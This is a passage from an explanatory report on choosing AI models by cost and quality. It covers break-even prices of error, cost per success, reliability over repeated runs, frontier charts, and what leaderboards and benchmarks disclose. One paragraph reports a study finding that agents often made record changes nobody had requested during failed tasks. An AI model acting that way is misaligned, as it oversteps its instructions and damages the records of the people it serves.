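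The paper gives two figures for the price of error at which the reasoning models became the better choice when speed didn't matter. It is $0.01 in the abstract and $0.20 in the detailed results and their chart. Even $0.20 is very low, since a mistake that takes a worker five minutes to fix costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour. The paper compares the average reward of the three reasoning models with that of the other three, so the result doesn't show which single model a buyer should choose.

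When waiting is expensive, errors must cost more before a slower reasoning model is worth choosing. In the detailed results, reasoning models were generally the better choice above $10 per error when time cost up to $5 per minute, and above $100 per error when it cost $10 per minute.

When speed didn't matter and an error cost more than $0.10, the large model Qwen3 235B generally did better alone than in cascades that ended with it. But a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even at $10,000 per error. Llama 3.1 405B made more mistakes than the smaller Llama but was much better at recognising them, so it passed the right questions on. It also graded all the answers in the study, but the researchers think this had little effect because it could see the correct answers.

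Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than running the model. This advice is reasonable when a query costs between $0.01 and $0.10, as theirs did, but it is less clearly right for agents that cost several dollars per task. A high price also doesn't guarantee a powerful model.

### Cost per success

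Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, rank models without asking the buyer for a price of error. For a given problem, they divide the expected cost of one attempt by the chance that the attempt succeeds:

cost-of-pass = C / R

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, it takes 1/R attempts on average to get a correct answer. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time therefore has a cost-of-pass of $0.40. If a model can never solve the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

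A similar measure for a whole test is cost per success, which is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved. In Moon's results it is $0.025 for Terra and $0.216 for Fable 5, so Terra looks almost nine times better. Ranking models this way implicitly sets a price on errors. If v is the lowest cost per success among the options, the option with that cost per success also has the lowest total cost when the price of an error, λ_E, equals v. For Moon's models, choosing by cost per success therefore picks the same model as pricing a mistake at 2.5 cents. That is right for someone who notices every mistake at once and tries again, but not for someone who acts on a wrong answer.

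Checking for mistakes also costs money. If checking an attempt costs k, the cost per success becomes (C + k) / R. With a $1 check, Terra is still cheaper, at $1.10 against $1.22 for Fable 5. At $2.67 per check, both models cost $2.89 per correct answer, the same as the break-even price of error. If checks cost more than $2.67, Fable 5 is cheaper because it needs fewer of them.

The assumption of independent retries is more disputed. Zellinger and Thomson call the reasoning behind cost-of-pass flawed because, they say, it treats a model's average accuracy as its chance of solving each question. That would be a mistake, as the discussion of retries showed, but Erol and colleagues define R separately for each problem, so their definition already allows for questions that a model nearly always fails.

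Calculating cost per success from a model's average success rate can greatly understate the cost of solving every problem. Suppose a model charges $1 per attempt and has a 90% chance of solving one problem and a 10% chance of solving another. Dividing $1 by the average success rate of 50% gives $2 per success. But retrying each problem until it is solved would cost an expected $1.11 for the first and $10 for the second, or $5.56 per problem. An analyst who wants the $5.56 figure needs many attempts at every problem to estimate the model's success rate on each.

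Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by adding a human expert as another option. For each problem, they use the expert or the model, whichever is cheaper, and then average the costs. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an expert combined with OpenAI's o3-mini cost $2.03 per problem. An expert combined with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper but weaker model, cost $14.67 because more of the work fell to the expert. The calculation assumes that the expert is almost always right and that the buyer knows in advance which problems to send to the model.

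### Succeeding every time

Many businesses need an agent that handles the same kind of request correctly every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested this with Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office and customer-service tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A language model plays the customer, and the agent passes only if it leaves the company's records exactly as they should be. Eighteen models attempted every task 20 times. These are the six with the highest average success:

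| Model | Average success | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks solved at least once | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 20.1% | 88.6% | $0.26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% | $0.29 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% | $0.24 |

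GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on average success but second when all 20 attempts must succeed. It solved 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and had mixed results on only 129, compared with 334 for GPT-5.4. A company could give Astra the tasks it always solves and keep the rest for its staff. With GPT-5.4, the company would often not know whether the next attempt would work.

A company with a good way to check results would instead prefer a model that solves more tasks at least once. Kimi K3 ranked first by that measure, Opus 5 ninth, and Astra eleventh.

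Retrying is risky in this kind of work, however, because failures are hard to notice and can do damage. In an analysis of nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, Li and colleagues found that 81% ended normally after the agent had used a tool that changes records. In 43% of the failures, the agent made a change nobody had asked for. A second attempt would start from records that the first had altered.

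The requirement of 20 successes in 20 attempts is somewhat arbitrary. A model with a 99% chance of solving a task would still fail at least once in 20 attempts 18% of the time, and 20 straight successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%. Li and colleagues' headline measure, pass^20, is less strict. It raises each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task solved 19 times out of 20 still earns 36% of full credit. Astra ranks second on that measure too. The researchers limited most models' responses to 4,096 tokens and used medium reasoning effort where they could set it, so the models might rank differently with other settings.

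The choice between average success and perfect reliability also changes the cost ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success, and Astra is eighth. Li and colleagues divided each model's total bill by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts. By that measure, GPT-5.4 is cheapest at $6.80, followed by Astra at $7.45 and Sol at $9.76, while Opus 5 costs $13.30. Each bill includes all 20 attempts at every task, so these figures are useful for comparing models but not for budgeting.

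Astra's position on the frontier depends on which token price is used. Li and colleagues used the cheapest suitable offer on OpenRouter on September 20, 2026, which was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, half of OpenAI's list price at the time. At the list price, Astra would cost about $14.90 per task solved all 20 times, and Opus 5 would dominate it.

The 18 models also show that the number of undominated options can differ from the formula's prediction. At Li and colleagues' prices, five models are undominated on total cost and average success. Requiring 20 successes as a third dimension adds only Astra, and counting tasks solved at least once as a fourth adds only Kimi K3. If the scores were independent, the expected numbers for two, three and four dimensions would be 3.5, 6.9 and 10.3. The three measures of success are closely related, so each new one adds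 fewer models than it would if they were independent. One of the five is MiniMax-M2.5, which solved 0.2% of its attempts and is undominated because it was the cheapest.

### Minimum quality and maximum cost

Many buyers set a limit instead of a price. A minimum-quality rule picks the cheapest option that is accurate enough, and a maximum-cost rule picks the most accurate option within a budget. Xie and colleagues mention existing systems that use each rule to assign models to roles in a workflow. These rules can select any option on the staircase, including those below the hull. For example, the choice is Terra at a minimum accuracy of 90%, the invented option at 95% and Fable 5 at 96%.

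Limits are easy to explain, and sometimes they reflect a real constraint, such as a contract that guarantees 95% accuracy or a school's fixed budget. Otherwise they can be wasteful. A 95% minimum rules out a model with 94.9% accuracy even if it costs a tenth as much as one that meets the minimum.

Small tests make minimum accuracy requirements unreliable too. With one more correct answer, Terra would have reached 96.7% and met a 95% minimum. Even Fable 5's perfect score doesn't establish an accuracy of at least 90%, because its confidence interval starts at 88.4%. A model would have to solve 72 problems without a mistake for its whole interval to be above 95%.

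Zellinger and Thomson think researchers focus too much on budgets. They suspect the habit comes from the IT industry, which sets targets for the cost and speed of its services. They argue that AI that does real work will bring in revenue. This is a good argument against an arbitrary cap, but it doesn't help an organisation that has no more money to spend. A buyer who has a choice can judge whether a limit is too strict by working out the price it implies. For example, requiring 96% accuracy means choosing Fable 5 over Terra and paying $2.89 for each mistake avoided.

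### Choosing the budget and the model together

The price of error can also determine how much to spend on each task. An expenditure-adjusted score is the score that, if it were free, would be worth as much to the user as the model at its best budget. If s(x) is the score when the model spends x dollars per task, and the value of solving a task equals the price of error, then

adjusted score = the highest value of s(x) − x / λ_E

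Take the two invented models from the discussion of budgets. At $0.10, $1, $10 and $100 per task, model A solved 40%, 55%, 60% and 60% of the tasks, and model B solved 10%, 40%, 70% and 85%. Using only those four budgets gives:

| Value of a solved task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% (spending $1) | 35% (spending $1) |
| $100 | 54% (spending $1) | 60% (spending $10) |
| $1,000 | 59% (spending $10) | 75% (spending $100) |

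Model A is better when a solved task is worth $20, and model B is better at the two higher values. The table compares each model at the budget that suits it rather than at one fixed budget. Analysts can use the same method to choose a reasoning-effort level.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume measures a whole frontier rather than a single model. On a chart of cost and quality, it is the area between the frontier's staircase line and a reference point that is worse than every option on both dimensions. A larger area means the frontier offers higher quality over a wider range of costs. With three dimensions, it is a volume.

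The analyst has to choose the reference point, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one company sells only Terra and another sells only Fable 5. With a reference point of $0.25 and 0% accuracy, Terra's area is 0.212 and Fable 5's is 0.034. With a reference point of $1 and 90% accuracy, Terra's area is 0.033 and Fable 5's is 0.078.

Xie and colleagues use hypervolume to measure how much of a known frontier a search method has found. They set the reference point at zero quality and 1.05 times the highest cost, so the most expensive option is always close to the edge of the measured area and adds little to it. Dropping Fable 5 from the frontier of Terra and Fable 5 would lose only 0.4% of the area, even though Fable 5 is the better choice for everyone whose mistakes cost more than $2.89. The search method described earlier kept nearly all of the area while missing a third of the frontier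 points, which could still matter to a buyer whose mistakes are expensive. Xie and colleagues also report how far the true frontier points are from the recommended ones, which helps to reveal such gaps.

Zellinger and Thomson object that comparing two frontiers by area is not very informative when they cover different ranges of cost. Hypervolume is useful for comparing search methods on the same set of options, but a buyer choosing a model should use a price or a limit.

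### Harms without a price

A priced score is a single number, like a composite benchmark score, but its weights are in dollars, the user sets them, and anyone who disagrees can change them. Supporters of pricing can also point out that every choice of model implies a price for mistakes. A company that picks Terra over Fable 5 to save money is acting as if a mistake costs less than $2.89, whether or not it has done the calculation. An analyst can publish this break-even price and let readers decide whether a mistake would cost them more or less.

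Critics reply that some harms are hard to price. The organisation that sets the price often doesn't suffer the harm, and it may lose nothing if, for example, an injured patient never sues. A price also implies that a large enough saving would justify the harm. Few people would accept that reasoning from a bank whose model turned down loan applicants because of their race, and it wouldn't be a legal defence either.

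The average cost of very rare disasters is hard to estimate for a different reason. A mistake that costs $10 million and happens once in a million queries adds $10 to the average cost of a query, about 50 times the difference in cost between Terra and Fable 5. No ordinary benchmark could show which model makes that mistake more often.

Buyers can combine the two approaches by first excluding any model that breaks a rule they will not compromise on, then assigning a monetary cost to the remaining models' ordinary mistakes. A benchmark can help with the first step only if it records such violations separately from other failures. Disasters too rare to appear in any test require other protection, such as having a person approve every large payment.

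## Writing up a comparison and checking someone else's

Calculating the $2.89 break-even between GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 requires only each model's cost and error rate. Readers with other needs can do the same calculation if a report includes the data used to make its chart.

### A reporting template

The table lists what to report, in roughly the order in which an analyst decides it:

| What to report | What goes wrong without it |
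|---|---|
| The intended use | Readers with different work assume that the winner suits them too |
| Model version, scaffold, effort setting, prompt, provider and test date | Nobody can repeat the test or tell which product earned the score |
| The tasks, their number and their weights | The analyst can pick weights afterwards that favour one model |
| Limits on tokens, time, money and submissions, and how many runs reached them | A model that ran out of budget looks like a weak model |
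| Input, cached and output tokens, the date of the prices, and total spending with failures | Readers can't update the costs, and models that fail expensively look cheap |
| The result and cost of every attempt at every task | Readers can't reweight the tasks or make paired comparisons |
| The options on the frontier, and whether it is a staircase or a hull | Two charts of the same data name different models |
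| Intervals for cost and quality, and how often each option stays on the frontier | One lucky task looks like a reason to pay more |
| The range of weights and error prices over which the choice holds | Readers can't tell whether the advice applies to them |

Like the weights, the use, configurations, tasks and limits are best fixed before the first run.

Leaving out the scaffold can make correct results look contradictory. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which covers runs with Claude Code, lists the model as on the frontier for CORE-Bench Hard. The university's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists the model as off the frontier because it covers runs with two other scaffolds.

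Results for each task should include the runs that crashed. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested 124 configurations on 420 office tasks. Its software saves a row after every task and records a crash as a failure, so every configuration is scored out of 420. If an agent passed 300 tasks and crashed on 42, leaving out the crashes would raise its score from 71% to 79%.

### A specimen report

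Moon's four configurations, written up in this order, need less than a page:

1. Intended use: solving contest mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. The results may not apply to other work.
2. Configurations: GPT-5.6 Terra at its default effort (medium), Claude Sonnet 5 at its default (high), Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly set to high, and Claude Fable 5 at its default (high). Each attempt was a separate request on July 18, 2026, with the same prompt template and no agent scaffold.
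3. Tasks: the 30 problems of AIME 2026, equally weighted. Both Sonnet 5 configurations attempted each problem five times, and the other two attempted each once.
4. Limits: 64,000 output tokens per call and no automatic retries. No call ran out of tokens.
5. Cost: $29.71 for all 360 calls at that day's prices, including calls that gave no correct answer. The total matches the providers' billing pages.
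6. Individual results: Moon's data release has one row per call.
7. Frontier: Terra and Fable 5, whether drawn as a staircase or a hull.
8. Uncertainty: Terra is clearly the cheapest. Fable 5 stays on the frontier in 83% to 87% of bootstrap redraws, but the results do not establish that it is more accurate than Terra.
9. Choice: Terra if a wrong answer costs less than $2.89, and Fable 5 if it costs more. The break-even could be as low as $0.37, and the data set no upper limit. With only one kind of task, there are no weights to vary.

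| Configuration | Mean cost per call (95% interval) | Correct answers | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default | $0.023 ($0.017 to $0.030) | 28 of 30 | 93% (78% to 99%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | $0.070 ($0.044 to $0.101) | 137 of 150 | 91% (81% to 99%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | $0.080 ($0.051 to $0.116) | 139 of 150 | 93% (83% to 100%) |
| Claude Fable 5, default | $0.216 ($0.112 to $0.367) | 30 of 30 | 100% (88% to 100%) |

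A complete version would also give each configuration's total input, cached and output tokens, so readers could recalculate costs after a price change.

If the tasks are public, the report should also explain why the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Moon used the 2026 contest because it took place in February, after the models' training data ended. For Anthropic's models, the gap was only about a month. In an early check, a Sonnet model at low effort solved two problems from the 2025 contest with about 10 output tokens each, too few to work out the answers. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest. Moon treats this as evidence, though not proof, that the model hadn't seen the newer problems before.

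### What five leaderboards disclose

Most public leaderboards now publish costs, but their methods differ. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Artificial Analysis, ARC Prize and the Open Agent Leaderboard all run fixed sets of tasks. The Open Agent Leaderboard pairs five agent scaffolds with five models on six benchmarks. Arena instead lets people use agents for their own work, randomly assigns models to sessions and measures how the sessions go.

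| Leaderboard | Cost unit | Failures | Effort settings | Uncertainty | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University's HAL (cost notice of October 5, 2026) | Dollars per benchmark run | Included in the run's cost | In the model's label | Most configurations ran once | Hull, starting at zero |
| Arena (August to October 2026) | Median dollars per task | Lower the score; effect on cost not stated | Separate entries | 95% intervals for scores | Staircase |
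| Open Agent Leaderboard (launched May 2026) | Mean dollars per task | Counts of planned and successful sessions | Not in the main data columns | Not in the main data columns | Yes, type not stated |
| Artificial Analysis (version 5.0.1, November 2026) | Weighted mean dollars per task | Up to 30 retries after an API error | Separate entries | One to five runs per task | "Pareto line", type not stated |
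| ARC Prize (undated, covers GPT-6 Astra) | Dollars per task at retail prices | Unfinished tasks count as wrong | Several levels, joined by lines | One run, no averaging | Scatter plot |

Unlike those of a fixed benchmark, Arena's costs come from real use, but they are not a good basis for a budget. The default figure is a median, and in Moon's study Fable 5's mean cost was about twice its median. Arena also counts at most the first three tasks in a session. Later tasks cost more because the agent rereads a longer history, and users stay longer with models they like, so counting every task would make popular models look expensive. The limit makes the comparison fairer but understates the cost for people who work in long sessions. They can view the frontier at the 95th percentile of cost, an option more leaderboards should offer.

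Arena's frontier also shows how quickly such a chart goes out of date. The Arena (2026) frontier of August 13 had nine configurations, led by Claude Opus 5 at high effort, with a median cost of $1.78 per task. An Arena frontier from after October 17 also had nine configurations, none of which was on the August list. The scores on the two lists are not directly comparable, because Arena measures each model against the average of the models on the site, which changes as new ones arrive. Arena also changed its method on November 18.

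Artificial Analysis has released eight versions of its Intelligence Index since June 2026, so a score from it means little without the version number. The company's definition of cost per task has changed too. In June, it was the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Benchmarking Methodology* now weights each benchmark's cost by its share of the index. This is an improvement, because 3,000 of the current index's 5,156 tasks are short knowledge questions from one benchmark that counts for only 15% of the index. But the company also uses live measurements of how often each model's input is cached, so a model's reported cost can change without a new test.

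Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists its two cheapest models at $0.00, so the higher-quality one is guaranteed a place on the Pareto frontier. A buyer should check how long the free price lasts and how much use it covers.

The Open Agent Leaderboard is the most useful of the five for comparing scaffolds, and its ranking lists their version numbers. In the top five entries, Claude Opus 4.5 costs $3.78 to $8.54 per task, depending on the scaffold, and solves 62% to 73% of the tasks. Failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, so averaging only the successful runs of an agent that succeeds 62% of the time would understate its cost per task by 7% to 17%.

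The type of frontier also changes which entries qualify on this leaderboard. The staircase includes four of the top five, while the hull includes only Gemini 3 Pro at $0.66 and the most expensive version of Opus 4.5.

ARC Prize's policy is to explain why it leaves out an effort level, for example because requests kept timing out. It also reports results separately for its own scaffold and for one that uses the provider's tools for managing long conversations. But it spends at most $10,000 on a run and shows only systems that cost less than that, so the chart would leave out a more expensive system even if it scored higher.

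### Warning signs

A reader should be cautious about a claimed place on the frontier if any of these is true:

- The cost axis shows a list price, or the analyst charged every token at one price.
- Each model appears at only one effort setting.
- An obvious rival is missing, such as a cheaper model from the same company.
- The test has only a few dozen tasks.
- The dollar figures have no date.
- The costs come from different scaffolds that treat cached input, retries or failed runs differently.

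A reported cost may be a token count multiplied by a list price rather than the amount actually spent. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, lists each model's tokens per task, a single price per million tokens and a total cost. All ten totals equal the tokens per task times that price times about 405 tasks. The price for Claude Haiku 4.5 is $5, its rate for output tokens, but most of the tokens agents use are input. If 90% of Haiku's tokens were input at $1 per million, the average price would be $1.40 and the total would be overstated 3.6-fold. The overstatement would differ between models with different shares of input, which could change their order on cost.

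*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, runs each model only at its maximum effort. It puts GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 on the frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than Opus 5 and scored lower, but it might join the frontier at medium effort. The paper acknowledges that the effort setting can affect the frontier. It also reports how often each model lost credit for a refusal or a badly formatted answer. GLM 5.2 got the format wrong in 12.1% of its attempts, so a clearer prompt might raise its score.

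*Looks Right, Works Right* (2026) tested how well models build mobile apps from screenshots, using 29 apps. In its results, GPT-5 dominates Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 had a Borda score of 0.542 at $0.50 per app, well ahead of Haiku's 0.339 at $1.40. Gemini was closer, with 0.513 at $0.64, and 29 apps may be too few to rank it against GPT-5 reliably. The chart's error bars show one standard deviation, which measures how much results vary from app to app. Dividing that by √29, or about 5.4, gives the standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is.

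### Two frontier claims from 2026

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long tasks at a computer's command line. A task counts as passed if the agent earns at least 95% of the available credit. Four models are on the frontier:

| Model | Cost per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | about $3.60 | less than 4.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | about $5 | 4.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | about $6 | 6.5% |
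| Grok 4.5 | about $11 | 28.3% |

The costs are estimates from token counts and public list prices, and the paper dates the prices to June 2026, so readers can update them. The weak point is the small number of successes. The three exact percentages match 2, 3 and 13 passes out of 46 tasks, which would mean that Hy3 passed at most one. With one pass fewer, MiniMax M3 would tie with Doubao at a higher price and drop off the frontier. The caption of the frontier chart does not mention intervals, so a reader looking only at the chart could easily miss how uncertain MiniMax M3's place is. Grok 4.5's place is much safer, since it passed ten more tasks than any cheaper model on the frontier. The lower end of this frontier is irrelevant to most buyers anyway, because an agent that fails more than nine times in ten is of little use to them even at a low price.

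*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) is a much better example. It compares thirteen agent configurations and puts four of them on the frontier: DeepSeek, Doubao, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and Claude Opus 5.5. The chart has 95% bootstrap intervals, and the paper checks whether the frontier depends on three accounting choices:

- Charging all input at the full price, without cache discounts, multiplied the average cost by 3.2 for Claude Fable 5.1 and by 9.5 for DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then joined the frontier.
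- Using only the 27 public tasks on which all thirteen configurations had scores also added Sonnet 5.5 and nothing else.
- Adding the cost of excluded runs raised the averages by at most 6% and did not change the frontier.

A reader can therefore be fairly confident about the four members of the frontier, at least with respect to these choices. Sonnet 5.5 is also worth considering if the reader's provider offers no cache discount.

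Opus 5.5 had scores on only 44 tasks and Fable 5.1 on only 30, so the main chart adjusts the scores for differences between tasks. This is reasonable, but it requires estimating how each model would have done on tasks where it has no score. The check on the 27 shared tasks avoids this problem, but the sample is small.

### The cost of full reporting

Testing can be expensive. HAL's organisers spent about $40,000 and still ran most configurations only once. Sun and colleagues cut SWE-Bench Pro to 44 tasks to afford testing several effort levels, and some of the resulting intervals are 28 points wide. Running four configurations once on 100 tasks would cost $4,320 at *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*'s average of $10.80 per task.

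Most of the template requires no extra runs. The test software already has the token counts, dates, limits and individual results, so the analyst only has to save them. Moon's entire study cost $33.04, and it reports more than many far larger studies. Running Terra and Fable 5 on 100 similar problems would cost about $24.

Teams that worry about leaking private test questions can still publish individual results by giving each one a task number and leaving out the question. Moon did this because of the contest's licence. HAL encrypts the full records of its agents' runs before publishing them, which keeps the answers out of automatically collected training data.

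A small team that cannot complete the whole template should at least report:

- the intended use, the exact configurations and the test date
- the number of tasks and how many each configuration solved
- total spending with failures, the tokens of each type and the date of the prices
- any limits, and how many runs reached them
- the price of error at which the choice would change

It should also keep a spreadsheet with one row per attempt, from which it can calculate intervals later.

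If the budget allows only a few dozen tasks, the team can test a cheap and an expensive model once on each task and count the tasks that only one of them solved. If the expensive model solved six that the cheap one failed, and the reverse never happened, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. A split of five to zero would happen about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. If the result is weaker than that, the team should choose the cheaper model unless its mistakes are expensive.
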